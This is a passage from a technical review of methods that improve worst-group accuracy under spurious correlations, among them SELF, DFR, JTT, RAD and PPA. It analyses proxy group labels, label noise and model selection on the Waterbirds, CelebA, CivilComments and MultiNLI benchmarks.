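| Early-stop disagreement | 93.0% ± 0.3 | 83.9% ± 0.9 | 79.1% ± 2.1 | 70.7% ± 2.5 | 81.7% |
| DFR | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% | 83.0% |

Early-stop disagreement is the only variant that does well on all four benchmarks, and its mean worst-group accuracy is 1.3 points below DFR's. Its average accuracy is also within about a point of DFR's on every benchmark. On CelebA, it beats class-balanced retraining by 10 points. LaBonte and colleagues write that it leads by up to 12 points, but that is dropout disagreement's margin on CelebA.

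Random selection performs surprisingly well. Its mean equals that of dropout disagreement and exceeds those of both error-based variants, mainly because of CivilComments.

On MultiNLI, by contrast, the error-based variants did best. Early-stop misclassification scored 2.5 points above DFR, although with three runs each that difference could be noise. The best variant therefore depends on the dataset, and a developer needs some group labels to identify it.

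### Selection or finetuning?

Random selection separates two possible sources of SELF's improvement. The first is finetuning from the ERM weights on a small set whose size and learning rate the developer has tuned. Random selection has this advantage too. The second is the choice of examples, which only the other variants have. For early-stop disagreement the improvement over class-balanced retraining divides as follows:

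| Benchmark | From finetuning on a small tuned set | From choosing by disagreement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | −1.5 | +1.9 | +0.4 |
| CelebA | +6.5 | +3.7 | +10.2 |
| CivilComments | +0.1 | −1.4 | −1.3 |
| MultiNLI | +0.3 | +5.7 | +6.0 |

On CelebA, random selection achieves nearly two thirds of the improvement. A random sample has on average the same mix of blond men and women as the full held-out set, or about 72 blond women and 5 blond men in 500 images, so better group balance is unlikely to explain this 6.5-point gain. Tuning may explain part of it, because LaBonte and colleagues ran class-balanced retraining with fixed settings. Staying close to the ERM weights may matter too, but the comparison changes the starting point, the amount of data and the tuning at once.

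The remaining 3.7 points correspond to about seven of the 180 blond men in the test set. Early-stop disagreement also had more chances to find a good setting, with 72 combinations of three checkpoints, six sizes and four learning rates, while random selection has no checkpoint to choose. Only about 2% of the CelebA images it selected showed blond men, so finding the worst group probably explains little of any gain there. LaBonte and colleagues suspect that the particular examples matter as well as their groups.

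MultiNLI provides the clearest evidence for selecting examples by disagreement. Its classes are already balanced, and selecting examples at random gained almost nothing, while selecting them by disagreement added nearly six points.

### Why a minority example should cause more disagreement

LaBonte and colleagues also prove that, under some simplifying assumptions, two models disagree more about a minority example than about a matching majority one. Suppose that both models compute a score like that of the earlier two-feature Waterbirds network, with an added term $j$ for all other features:

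$$\text{score}(x) = \alpha\, c + \beta\, s + j.$$

This time the core feature $c$ always points to the correct class. The spurious feature $s$ points to the correct class in the majority group and the wrong class in the minority group.

The proof assumes that the two models have identical features and differ only in their weights, $(\alpha_1, \beta_1)$ for the ERM network and $(\alpha_2, \beta_2)$ for the other model. It also assumes that the total weight is the same, so that $\alpha_1 + \beta_1 = \alpha_2 + \beta_2$. The argument then takes four steps:

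1. Subtract one score from the other. The term $j$ cancels and leaves $(\alpha_1 - \alpha_2)\,c + (\beta_1 - \beta_2)\,s$.
2. Write $\Delta$ for $\beta_1 - \beta_2$. Because the totals are equal, $\alpha_1 - \alpha_2 = -\Delta$, and the gap between the scores has size $|\Delta|\,|c - s|$.
3. In the majority group $c$ and $s$ have the same sign and partly cancel, so $|c - s|$ is the difference between their sizes. In the minority group they have opposite signs, so $|c - s|$ is the sum of their sizes. The sum exceeds the difference by $2\min(|c|, |s|)$.
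4. Turn each score into a probability of "waterbird" by the rule $(1 + b \cdot \text{score})/2$, where $b$ is a positive constant. The total variation distance between two predictions is then the difference between these probabilities, which is $b/2$ times the gap in scores. It is larger for the minority example by
$$b\,\min(|c|, |s|)\,|\beta_1 - \beta_2|.$$

(The printed proof has a minus sign where step 1 has its central plus. Taken literally, that would reverse the conclusion, but the next printed line is correct.)

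In this example, a waterbird has $c = 1$, and $s$ is $+0.8$ on water and $-0.8$ on land. The ERM network relies more on the background, with $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\beta_1 = 2$, while the other model has $\alpha_2 = 2$ and $\beta_2 = 1$.

| | ERM network | Other model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 2.6 | 2.8 | 0.2 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.6 | 1.2 | 1.8 |

The gap is nine times as large for the bird on land. Swapping the two models' weights leaves both gaps unchanged, so it doesn't matter which model relies more on the background. JTT, by contrast, needs a reference classifier that does badly on the minority groups.

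#### Do the assumptions hold?

Dropout in the last layer exactly satisfies the assumption that the two models share features, because it does not change the rest of the network. The assumption is only approximate for an earlier checkpoint. LaBonte and colleagues cite evidence that networks learn most of their features early in training, but a checkpoint at 10% of training may still have different features from the final network.

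Equal total weight is harder to defend. The paper's justification is that early stopping hardly changes accuracy on data with the original group mix. But similar accuracy can't establish that two models have similar total weights, because doubling every weight in a linear classifier, including the intercept, doesn't change its predictions.

The argument also works under a weaker assumption. The two models' total weights needn't match, as long as one model has the higher core weight and the other has the higher spurious weight. If the core weights differ by $A$ and the spurious weights by $B$, the gap is $|A\,c + B\,s|$, which is larger for the minority example whenever $A$ and $B$ have opposite signs.

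If both weights grow together, the result reverses. Suppose the earlier checkpoint in the example has weights of 0.5 and 1, half of those in the final ERM network. The gap is then 1.3 for the waterbird on water and 0.3 for the one on land, so ranking by score gap would favour the majority group. This case is plausible because longer training on the logistic loss often makes weights larger.

Real networks are partly protected against it because softmax probabilities level off near 0 and 1, while the straight-line rule in step 4 does not. Halving weights of 4 and 8 changes the probability of "waterbird" by less than 0.01 for the bird on water and by about 0.15 for the bird on land.

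The theorem also compares only pairs of examples that differ solely in the sign of $s$. A waterbird on very conspicuous water, with $c = 1$ and $s = 3$, has a gap of 2, so it ranks above the bird on land. We therefore can't use the theorem to predict how many minority examples the top $n$ will contain. LaBonte and colleagues call the theorem a proof of concept, which seems right.

Their experiments use KL divergence, while the theorem uses total variation distance. Switching the experiments to total variation distance gave 92.4%, 81.6%, 80.7% and 68.1% on the four benchmarks, similar to the original results given the variation between runs. This supports the theorem's choice of distance but doesn't test its assumptions about features and weights.

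### Why errors fail on CivilComments

On CivilComments, the two error-based variants scored 15 to 18 points below random selection, while early-stop disagreement scored within 1.4 points of it.

JTT assumes that a network starts out with low accuracy on the worst group and improves. LaBonte and colleagues point out that on CivilComments, accuracy on the worst group (toxic comments that mention an identity) fell during ERM training. An early checkpoint does relatively well on these comments, so its errors don't identify them well. Disagreement between the checkpoint and the final network can still identify them, because the two models only need to differ in how much they rely on the identity mention.

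This can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy on the worst group falls, the final network's errors should be a better guide than the checkpoint's, but choosing by the final network's errors gave the lowest score (62.7%). Both error-based variants also chose more worst-group comments than group balance requires, so the selected sets didn't lack them.

The second explanation concerns the kind of example that has a high loss. LaBonte and colleagues found that the last layer still had low accuracy on misclassified examples after being finetuned on them. In 2023, they described misclassification as a sign of difficulty rather than uncertainty, which they associated with disagreement.

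The earlier two-feature Waterbirds network shows the difference. It gives the bird a weight of 2 and the background a weight of 2.94, and the core feature is noisy, so some waterbirds look like landbirds. Here are three waterbirds, with the disagreement that step 2 of the proof would predict:

| Waterbird | $c$ | $s$ | ERM score | Loss | Disagreement, as a multiple of $\lvert\Delta\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
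| Clear bird, on water | +1 | +1 | +4.94 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Clear bird, on land | +1 | −1 | −0.94 | 1.27 | 2 |
| Looks like a landbird, on land | −1 | −1 | −4.94 | 4.95 | 0 |

Ranking by loss puts the third bird first. Both of its features point to the wrong class, so the last layer could fit it only by treating birds that look like landbirds as waterbirds. Ranking by disagreement puts the second bird first, and the last layer can fit that one by giving the background less weight. Like the third bird, wrongly labelled examples have high loss because their features point to a different class from their label. Toxicity is partly a matter of opinion, so CivilComments probably has many wrongly labelled comments among its highest-loss examples.

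"Cannot fit" is slightly too strong. BERT, the language network in these experiments, gives the last layer 768 features, enough for a linear layer to separate almost any 500 comments in principle. A short finetuning run from the ERM weights doesn't achieve this separation, and a layer that did would mostly have memorised exceptions.

The fall in worst-group accuracy may also be due more to the training recipe than to CivilComments. In 2024, LaBonte and colleagues traced it to class-balanced upsampling, which had also weakened the "free lunch" baseline. They concluded that methods that assume improvement during training, such as JTT, may be justified only with appropriate class balancing. Error-based selection might therefore do less badly with a network trained on a class-balanced subset, although this would not solve the problem of mislabelled or ambiguous comments.

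### Is it less than 3% of the class labels?

According to the abstract of the SELF paper, the method nearly matches DFR with "less than 3% of the held-out class annotations". The paper doesn't explain how it calculates this figure. The percentages below are several values of $n$ divided by the size of each held-out set.

| Examples selected | Waterbirds (600) | CelebA (9,934) | CivilComments (22,590) | MultiNLI (41,231) | All four together |
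|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.3% | 0.2% | 0.09% | 0.05% | 0.1% |
| 100 | 16.7% | 1.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| 500 | 83.3% | 5.0% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 2.7% |

The claim holds for the two text benchmarks at every $n$ that LaBonte and colleagues tried, and for CelebA at every $n$ except 500. On Waterbirds it holds only for $n = 10$. Pooling the four benchmarks with 500 labels on each gives 2.7%, which may be where the figure comes from, but on Waterbirds alone, 500 labels would cover most of the held-out set. Accuracy also tended to rise with $n$, except on MultiNLI, where it peaked at around $n = 50$, so the smallest label budgets generally didn't give the best accuracy.

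Finding a good $n$ also requires labels. For one pair of models, the top 10 examples are also in the top 500, so trying all six sizes requires 500 class labels. But each of the three checkpoints produces its own ranking, and if their top examples hardly overlap, the full search could require up to 1,500 labels on the larger benchmarks. These counts exclude the half of the validation set used for model selection. Those examples need both class and group labels, though LaBonte and colleagues report that a small fraction of them can suffice.

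A random sample of the same size needs exactly as many class labels, so disagreement doesn't account for the reduction in labels. With 500 labels, random selection would have done at least as well as disagreement on CivilComments, but nearly six points worse on MultiNLI.

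## How accurate are proxy groups, and how accurate must they be?

A proxy for a minority group can include examples from other groups, which lowers its precision, or miss minority examples, which lowers its recall. Precision is the share of flagged examples that belong to the minority group, and recall is the share of minority examples that the proxy flags. Suppose the data contain 100 blond men. If a reference classifier flags 200 blond people as probable men, and 50 of them are men, its precision is 25% and its recall is 50%.

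Both measures also apply to human group labels, because people make mistakes. Even a low error rate can give poor precision when the group is rare.

### How a few wrong labels spoil a rare group

Suppose that the minority group makes up a share $\pi$ of its class, and that each group label is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, whichever group the example belongs to. Then a share $\pi(1-\varepsilon)$ of the class consists of correctly marked minority examples, and a share $(1-\pi)\varepsilon$ consists of majority examples wrongly marked as minority. The precision of the minority label is therefore

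$$\frac{\pi(1-\varepsilon)}{\pi(1-\varepsilon) + (1-\pi)\varepsilon}.$$

If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels in each group is wrong, recall is $1-\varepsilon$. Men make up 5.7% of the blond people in CelebA's training set. If 5% of the gender labels are wrong, annotators mark about 1,318 of the 1,387 blond men correctly, but they also mark 1,144 of the 22,880 blond women as men. Recall is 95%, but precision is only 54%.

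Precision is exactly 50% when the error rate $\varepsilon$ equals the group's share $\pi$ of its class, so most examples marked as belonging to the group are correctly marked only if the error rate is below that share. The limit is 5.7% on CelebA and 2.2% for MultiNLI's entailments with a negation. On the Waterbirds validation set, where each background makes up half of each class, labels with a 5% error rate still have 95% precision.

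The 50% mark matters because precision limits how much of a class's weight reweighting can give to the minority group. Suppose training gives every flagged example the same weight $\lambda$ and every other example a weight of 1. As $\lambda$ grows, the flagged examples come to dominate their class, and the minority group's share of the class's weight approaches the precision. If the flags are better than chance, no finite $\lambda$ can raise the share above the precision. Reweighting therefore cannot give blond men and women equal weight if fewer than half of the people flagged as blond men are men. Recall affects how many different minority examples share the extra weight.

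Ordinary group balancing stays well short of this limit. It gives half of the class's weight to the people marked as men and half to those marked as women. With 5% of labels wrong, men make up 54% of those marked as men and 0.3% of those marked as women, so they receive about 27% of the weight, which corresponds to a $\lambda$ of about 9. Giving men and women equal weight would take a $\lambda$ of about 125, and half of the class's weight would then depend on noisy labels and a small effective sample.

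Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, measured the damage from wrong labels by flipping gender labels at random in half of CelebA's validation set. They then cut the apparent groups to equal size and retrained the last layer. The table compares their results with predictions based on the share of men, which the flipped labels dilute. These predictions are interpolated from accuracies in a 2023 experiment in which LaBonte and colleagues varied the share of blond men directly.

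| Wrong gender labels | Precision for blond men | Men's true share of blond weight | Predicted worst-group accuracy | Measured, one subset | Measured, average of ten subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 50% | 89% | 86.1% | 87.3% |
| 5% | 54% | 27% | 84% | 84.1% | 83.8% |
| 10% | 35% | 18% | 81% | 83.0% | 79.2% |
| 20% | 20% | 11% | 76% | 78.8% | 77.3% |

Dilution seems to explain most of the loss, since the predictions are within about three points of the measurements. The measurements are noisy. A second set of single-subset runs in the paper's appendix gives 76.4% at a 10% error rate, compared with 83.0% in the main results.

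Stromberg and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly as $\varepsilon$ rises and reaches ERM's level at $\varepsilon = 0.5$, where the labels are random and balancing has no effect. The model has two equally common classes, groups that differ only in their average features, and a spurious direction unrelated to the core one. It also assumes unlimited data and a squared loss. Under these assumptions, balancing by discarding examples gives the same worst-group accuracy as balancing by reweighting them.

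### Regularised annotation of domains

These losses raise the possibility that a proxy could outperform human labels that contain mistakes. Stromberg and colleagues tested this with a method called regularised annotation of domains (RAD), which works only with saved features:

1. Fit a linear classifier to the held-out examples, using their class labels and a very strong $\ell_1$ penalty.
2. Flag every example that this classifier gets wrong.
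3. Fit the final last layer on all the held-out examples, giving each flagged one extra weight. This step uses an $\ell_1$ penalty of its own.

DFR can use an $\ell_1$ penalty to favour core features, and RAD can use one to find the spurious attribute, because they apply it to different data. In the earlier two-feature Waterbirds example, the background matches the class for 95% of the birds, while the noisy core feature predicts it correctly for only 84%, so a penalty strong enough to leave one feature keeps the background. On group-balanced data, the background doesn't predict the class, so the same penalty would keep the core feature.

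Switching the penalty in step 1 to one on squared weights lowered worst-group accuracy from 83.5% to 68.4% on CelebA and from 81.6% to 51.2% on CivilComments. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds hardly changed.

The next table gives the better score from two methods that balance the retraining set by group labels, one by discarding examples and the other by reweighting them. The last column gives the better score from the corresponding two methods that balance classes instead. RAD trains without group labels, so its score doesn't depend on the error rate. The coloured-digits task is to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9, and colour matches the class in 90% of the images.

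| Benchmark | Group labels, 0% wrong | 5% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | RAD | Class balancing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 86.1% | 84.1% | 83.0% | 78.8% | 83.5% | 74.5% |
| MultiNLI | 74.3% | 69.2% | 66.2% | 65.9% | 68.5% | 65.5% |
| Coloured digits | 95.7% | 94.8% | 94.3% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 91.9% |
| Waterbirds | 92.1% | 91.7% | 92.1% | 92.4% | 92.5% | 91.4% |
| CivilComments | 81.1% | 81.0% | 81.1% | 81.3% | 81.6% | 81.6% |

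According to the abstract, RAD beats methods that rely on group labels when only 5% of those labels are wrong. It does so on Waterbirds and CivilComments, but it also beats them there when every label is correct. Wrong labels have little effect on either benchmark, because the Waterbirds retraining set already has balanced backgrounds and most toxic comments in CivilComments mention an identity. Class balancing alone matches RAD on CivilComments, so RAD's result there is little evidence of how well it finds groups.

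The other benchmarks are more informative. When 5% of group labels are wrong on CelebA and MultiNLI, RAD beats one of the two group-label methods and loses to the other. It beats both at 10% on those datasets and at 15% on the coloured digits. RAD therefore seems about as useful as group labels with an error rate of 5% to 10%. With perfect labels, human annotation outperforms RAD by 2.6 points on CelebA and 5.8 points on MultiNLI.

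Random flips are a convenient but probably unrealistic model of human error. Annotators make most of their mistakes on ambiguous images, which may be more common in some groups than in others. Stromberg and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Wei and colleagues in which up to 40% of human class labels were wrong, and suggest that group labels may be about as unreliable. But 40% is an upper extreme for class labels, and recording whether a bird has water behind it is probably an easier task.

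Stromberg and colleagues also implemented the misclassification version of SELF. They reproduced its published accuracy on Waterbirds and CelebA and its poor result on CivilComments, but on MultiNLI they reached only 64.0%, compared with the 72.2% that LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023.

### Removing the class to expose the background

RAD's results don't directly measure the precision of its flags. *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) reports precision and recall for its method, PPA, which tries to make the reference classifier worse at recognising the core feature. PPA uses CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP turns an image or text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and gives matching images and texts similar embeddings.

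PPA has three steps, and trains only linear layers on CLIP's image embeddings.

**Project.** The developer writes a short text for each class, such as "a photo of a waterbird", and CLIP turns it into an embedding. If these embeddings form the rows of a matrix $Z$, the matrix

$$\Pi = I - Z^\top (ZZ^\top)^{-1} Z$$

removes from an image embedding everything that lies in the directions of the class names. For one class name with an embedding $z$ of length 1, this amounts to replacing $x$ with $x - (z^\top x)\,z$. PPA then trains a linear classifier to predict the class from what remains. During training it adds the logarithm of each class's frequency to that class's score, so that errors don't pile up in the rarer class as they did with JTT.

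**Probe.** An example's proxy group is its class combined with whether the biased classifier got it right, which gives four proxy groups for two classes. PPA trains a second linear classifier $h$ on the full embeddings to predict the proxy group $\hat g$, by minimising

$$-\ln \frac{\exp\big(h(x)_{\hat g} + \tau \ln \hat\beta_{\hat g}\big)}{\sum_{g'} \exp\big(h(x)_{g'} + \tau \ln \hat\beta_{g'}\big)},$$

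where $\hat\beta_g$ is the share of training examples in proxy group $g$ and $\tau$ is a setting near 1. Because the added term already accounts for how common each group is, $h$ doesn't have to. At test time PPA drops the term, which treats all groups as equally common.

In its aggregate step, PPA sums the weights of the proxy groups that share a class. This produces an ordinary classifier with one score per class, so it doesn't require guessing a group at test time.

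The first step works for the same reason that leaving a variable out of a regression inflates the weight of a related variable. Zhu and colleagues prove that removing core features raises the weight that a linear regression gives the spurious feature, if that feature is positively correlated with what the removed features contributed. In the two-feature Waterbirds example, the background's weight rises from 0.76 to 0.90 when the bird feature is removed. The earlier table for a background-only reference shows that this classifier's errors would identify the minority groups perfectly.

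Projecting out a real text embedding removes the core feature only approximately. The embedding of "waterbird" may also encode some water, so projecting it out could remove part of the background that the reference classifier needs. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail where CLIP has little information about the classes, such as diseases in X-rays.

The proof behind the third step is flawed. Zhu and colleagues claim that the combined classifier minimises the average of the groups' error rates. The best rule for this divides each group's probability by the group's frequency and adds the results within each class. PPA instead adds the logarithms of those results, which is equivalent to multiplying the results, and Zhu and colleagues treat the two rules as interchangeable in their proof. Suppose the logarithms are 3 and −5 for one class and both 0 for the other. The best rule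 picks the first class (a total of about 20 against 2), while PPA picks the second (0 against −2). The rules agree in simple cases like the two-feature example, where the background terms cancel. The support for PPA is therefore mainly experimental.

#### Precision, recall and final accuracy

Zhu and colleagues measured how well three methods identify the worst group in the Waterbirds training set, using CLIP's version of ResNet-50. The third method, contrastive adapters, looks for errors CLIP makes when it classifies images without further training. The two right-hand columns are calculated from the percentages. The recall figures match a worst group of 56 images, the number of waterbirds on land.

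| Method | Recall | Precision | Worst-group images found | Images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive adapters | 46.4% | 15.6% | 26 of 56 | about 167 |
| JTT | 78.6% | 24.1% | 44 of 56 | about 183 |
| PPA | 80.4% | 44.3% | 45 of 56 | about 102 |

PPA's reference classifier finds about as many waterbirds on land as JTT's and flags far fewer other images. Its precision of 44.3% is hard to interpret, though, because the paper doesn't make clear whether flagged landbirds count toward it. If they do, even a perfect detector of mismatched backgrounds would have a precision of only 23%, since it would also flag the 184 landbirds on water, and PPA could have found at most 57 of those landbirds. If they don't, PPA wrongly flagged about 57 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water.

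A comparison with true group labels is more useful. The table shows worst-group accuracy for several versions of the method, all using the same network. MetaShift consists of photographs of cats and dogs, and the spurious attribute is whether the background is indoors or outdoors.

| Version | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear classifier | 7.9% | 11.9% | 75.4% |
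| Projection, no correction for group size | 54.4% | 29.4% | 86.2% |
| Correction for group size, no projection | 81.6% | 70.0% | 89.2% |
| PPA (both) | 84.3% | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| Correction for group size, true groups | 86.8% | 91.5% | 91.3% |

Replacing the proxy groups with true ones would add only 2.5 points on Waterbirds and half a point or less on the other two datasets. On CelebA, the gain is smaller than that from correctly classifying one more of the 180 blond men in the test set. Better proxies matter most on CelebA, where projection adds 21 points. On Waterbirds, projection adds less than three, so most of PPA's 23-point lead over JTT there must come from how PPA trains on the groups.

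The training recipe also explains why PPA scores higher than DFR with this network (84.3% against 73.2% on Waterbirds, and 91.1% against 80.0% on CelebA). The last row of the table is the fair comparison with true labels, because it uses PPA's own recipe. With a larger CLIP network, DFR scores higher on Waterbirds (89.7% against 87.2%) and PPA scores higher on CelebA (90.4% against 85.6%).

Zhu and colleagues also tested PPA's tolerance of errors by assigning a percentage of training examples a random subgroup within their class. Worst-group accuracy stayed high as long as they randomised less than 10% of the examples. With two subgroups per class, a random label is right half the time, so less than 5% of the labels changed. By the formula above, that much noise could still mean that nearly half of the examples in a group as rare as blond men are wrongly labelled.

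A short 2026 report, *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, also finds that an imprecise proxy can still be useful. Its detector flags Waterbirds training images by how sensitive a fully trained network is to changes in the image. It flags about twice as many images as the minority groups contain, so at least half of the flags are wrong. Retraining on the proxy groups raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, while the majority groups lost one or two points. The report concludes that recall matters more than precision, because giving extra weight to a majority example that the network already classifies correctly does little harm.

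That conclusion is plausible at this level of precision but doesn't extend to much lower levels. JTT's CelebA error set from 2021 contained more than eight blond women for each blond man, which made equal weight impossible. The 2026 report is also very limited evidence, as it acknowledges, because it covers one dataset and one run and doesn't compare other methods under the same conditions.

### SELF's selected sets

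SELF, which finetunes the last layer on a few selected examples, provides a different test of whether better proxies lead to better classifiers. LaBonte and colleagues reported in 2023 the precision of each selection, which is the share of selected examples that came from the worst group, or from two groups when ERM did similarly badly on both. Each table cell gives this share first and the worst-group accuracy second.

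| Selection | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% / 91.1% | 1% / 80.2% | 7% / 80.5% | 2% / 65.0% |
| Misclassification | 45% / 92.6% | 25% / 83.0% | 51% / 62.7% | 4% / 72.2% |
| Early-stop misclassification | 45% / 92.2% | 7% / 80.4% | 37% / 65.8% | 20% / 73.3% |
| Dropout disagreement | 55% / 92.3% | 13% / 85.7% | 13% / 69.9% | 3% / 68.7% |
| Early-stop disagreement | 67% / 93.0% | 2% / 83.9% | 24% / 79.1% | 4% / 70.7% |
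| Group balance (DFR) | 50% / 92.4% | 25% / 87.0% | 25% / 81.8% | 33% / 70.8% |

(The shares for random selection are those of the whole held-out set. The appendix table that lists the shares prints different accuracies from the main results used here, including 79% instead of 69.9% for dropout disagreement on CivilComments. The shares may therefore come from different runs.)

On CelebA, blond men made up 25% of the examples selected by misclassification, the same share as in a group-balanced set, and about 2% of those selected by early-stop disagreement. The two methods' accuracies differ by less than a point. On CivilComments, accuracy mostly fell as the share of worst-group comments rose, and the two sets with the largest shares gave the lowest accuracies. On the other three benchmarks, every method that selected a larger share of worst-group examples than random selection also had higher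 accuracy, but larger shares did not reliably give larger gains. On MultiNLI, for example, a share of 4% gave nearly the same accuracy as 20%.

These results are compatible with the controlled experiments by Hill and colleagues, which kept the source and amount of data the same and found that better group balance raised accuracy. SELF's variants differ in balance, but also in how many examples they select and which ones. On CelebA, the size of the selected set must have varied, because 25% of 500 images would be 125 blond men, and the held-out set has only about 91.

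The selected sets also differ in difficulty. After finetuning on the misclassified examples, the last layer got 25% of them right on CelebA, 0.4% on CivilComments and 0.2% on MultiNLI. When examples were selected by early-stop disagreement, it got 80%, 58% and 53% of them right. But difficulty doesn't explain everything either, since the two error-based variants gave the best accuracies on MultiNLI even though the last layer fit almost none of their examples. A developer therefore can't judge a selected set by its group composition alone.

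### Why a wrong class label looks like a minority example

The proxies described so far assume that the class labels are correct. If an annotator records a landbird on land as a waterbird, a reference classifier that relies on the background predicts "landbird", which counts as an error. A real waterbird on land has the same recorded class and gets the same prediction, so an error-based proxy puts both birds in the same group.

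When a class label is wrong, a more accurate reference classifier doesn't help, because it too will disagree with the label. In the two-feature Waterbirds example, 84% of the ERM network's errors are birds on mismatched backgrounds. That share drops to 38% if 5% of the class labels are flipped at random, to 24% if 10% are flipped, and to 14% if 20% are flipped. It drops because there are 19 birds on matching backgrounds for every one on a mismatched background, so most of the mislabelled birds are on matching backgrounds.

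For a reference that uses only the background, flipping a class label has exactly the same effect on the flags as flipping a group label, so the formula for noisy group labels applies. But flipping a class label does more harm in training. A blond woman wrongly marked as a man still has the correct class label, so giving her extra weight only reduces the men's share of the weight in that group. But a non-blond man wrongly recorded as blond trains the last layer on an incorrect class label, and the proxy multiplies the weight of that example.

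Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024) measured the result in a related study, *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading*. They trained the networks on the original labels, flipped class labels at random in the held-out data, and retrained the last layer. The table gives worst-group accuracy. The group-balancing rows use correct group labels, and "RAD after voting" is their proposed repair.

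| Benchmark and method | 0% wrong | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, group balancing | 85.7% | 84.6% | 84.1% | 83.1% |
| CelebA, RAD | 83.9% | 81.8% | 0% | 0% |
| CelebA, misclassification SELF | 83.5% | 60.5% | 60.0% | 60.7% |
| CelebA, RAD after voting | 83.9% | 83.2% | 82.3% | 79.5% |
| Waterbirds, group balancing | 92.3% | 89.5% | 86.9% | 78.1% |
| Waterbirds, RAD | 91.2% | 79.3% | 50.7% | 19.5% |
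| Waterbirds, misclassification SELF | 92.8% | 7.6% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Waterbirds, RAD after voting | 90.9% | 90.7% | 89.9% | 86.9% |

Group balancing loses little accuracy because random flips in both directions mostly cancel out. The error-based methods can fail completely. The most striking case is SELF on Waterbirds, where accuracy falls to 7.6% with 10% of labels wrong, far below guessing. The high-loss examples that SELF selects will mostly be mislabelled birds, so the retrained layer seems to learn to reverse its answers.

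The repair replaces each held-out example's class label with the most common label among its nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. If 20% of labels are wrong at random and all the neighbours truly share a class, a vote among five neighbours is wrong 5.8% of the time and a vote among eleven 1.2%. One round of voting restored most of RAD's accuracy. On Waterbirds with 30% of class labels wrong, RAD after voting beat group balancing without voting by nearly nine points.

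Voting depends on the classes forming separate clusters. A blond man whose nearest neighbours are men with other hair colours would lose his correct label, although voting didn't reduce RAD's accuracy on CelebA when the labels were clean. Stromberg and colleagues don't recommend voting to correct group labels, because a network trained to separate classes won't necessarily separate the groups within them as clearly. The networks in these experiments also learned their features from clean labels, which a developer with unreliable labels would not have.

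Another option is to choose examples without looking at their class labels. A 2022 method by Oh and colleagues trains a full network and selects examples by how uncertain a model's predictions are. Stromberg and colleagues compared it with their repair on Waterbirds. With clean labels, its worst-group accuracy was 82.8%, lower than the repair's, but it was still 81.8% with 30% of labels wrong. Disagreement SELF should have some of the same protection, since a wrong label can't affect which examples two models disagree about, but Stromberg and colleagues tested only the misclassification version of SELF.

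### Groups labelled by vision-language models

A developer can also avoid a reference classifier's errors by using a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, to label whether each picture contains water or a man. These labels don't depend on the recorded class or on whether a classifier has learned the shortcut, but the developer has to know which attribute to label.

*SPELUNKA* (2026) finds candidate attributes by using captioning models to extract what appears in a collection of images, then labels the images with vision-language models. On sets of jewellery and of happy faces, the share of images with each label closely tracked the true share. On Waterbirds, the method frequently extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" without access to bird or background labels. According to a figure caption in the paper, the images came from the test set, where each bird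 class has equal numbers of both backgrounds, so the result shows that the method can find the backgrounds but is weaker evidence that it can find their correlation with the birds.

A model can estimate a group's frequency correctly and still put the wrong people in the group. If 5.7% of blond people are men, a model that marks 5.7% of them as men has the right frequency, even if it misses some of the men and marks an equal number of women instead.

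*Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) compares labels for individual images, using attributes that people might want to keep private. The three open models it tested rarely missed an attribute that was present, but they often reported attributes that the human annotators had not recorded. Precision was therefore notably lower for "present" labels than for "absent" ones. The annotators may have missed some of these attributes, since each had a long list to check.

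For most attributes and models, balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on images with and without the attribute) was above 75%. An accuracy of 75% would be too low for a rare group. If a model were right about 75% of blond men and 75% of blond women in CelebA, only 15% of the blond people it marked as men would be men. If it were right about 99% of each, that share would be 86%. Gender and background are probably easier to recognise than many private attributes, so a good model may come closer to 99%, but a developer would need some human group labels to check.

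## How many group labels does model selection still use?

Most methods that train without group labels still use them in a validation set, where worst-group accuracy is the criterion for choosing settings such as how strongly to favour badly predicted examples and when to stop training. These labels determine which model the developer keeps, but they don't change any model's weights.

Using group labels for model selection can matter as much as the training method. *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information* (Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues, 2023) lists two sets of results for ordinary ERM. Worst-group accuracy was 86.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA with group labels for model selection, and 72.6% and 47.2% without them. The two sets come from different papers, so selection may not account for the whole difference.

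JTT also depends on model selection. In *Take One Gram of Neural Features, Get Enhanced Group Robustness*, Roburin, Corbière and colleagues (2022) trained it without early stopping and got 56.0% worst-group accuracy on CelebA, 25 points below the figure Liu and colleagues published. They say the published figure came from a model at about the third epoch, when worst-group accuracy was high and average accuracy was still low. A developer would need group labels to know to stop there.

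### Which methods choose their settings with group labels?

| Method | Group labels used to fit the model | Group labels used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | Training set | Validation set |
| DFR | Validation set | Same validation set |
| JTT, CNC, AFR | None | Validation set |
| SELF | None | Half the validation set |
| EIIL | None | Indirectly, through settings tuned for group DRO |
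| Class-balanced last-layer retraining | None | None, because its settings are fixed in advance |

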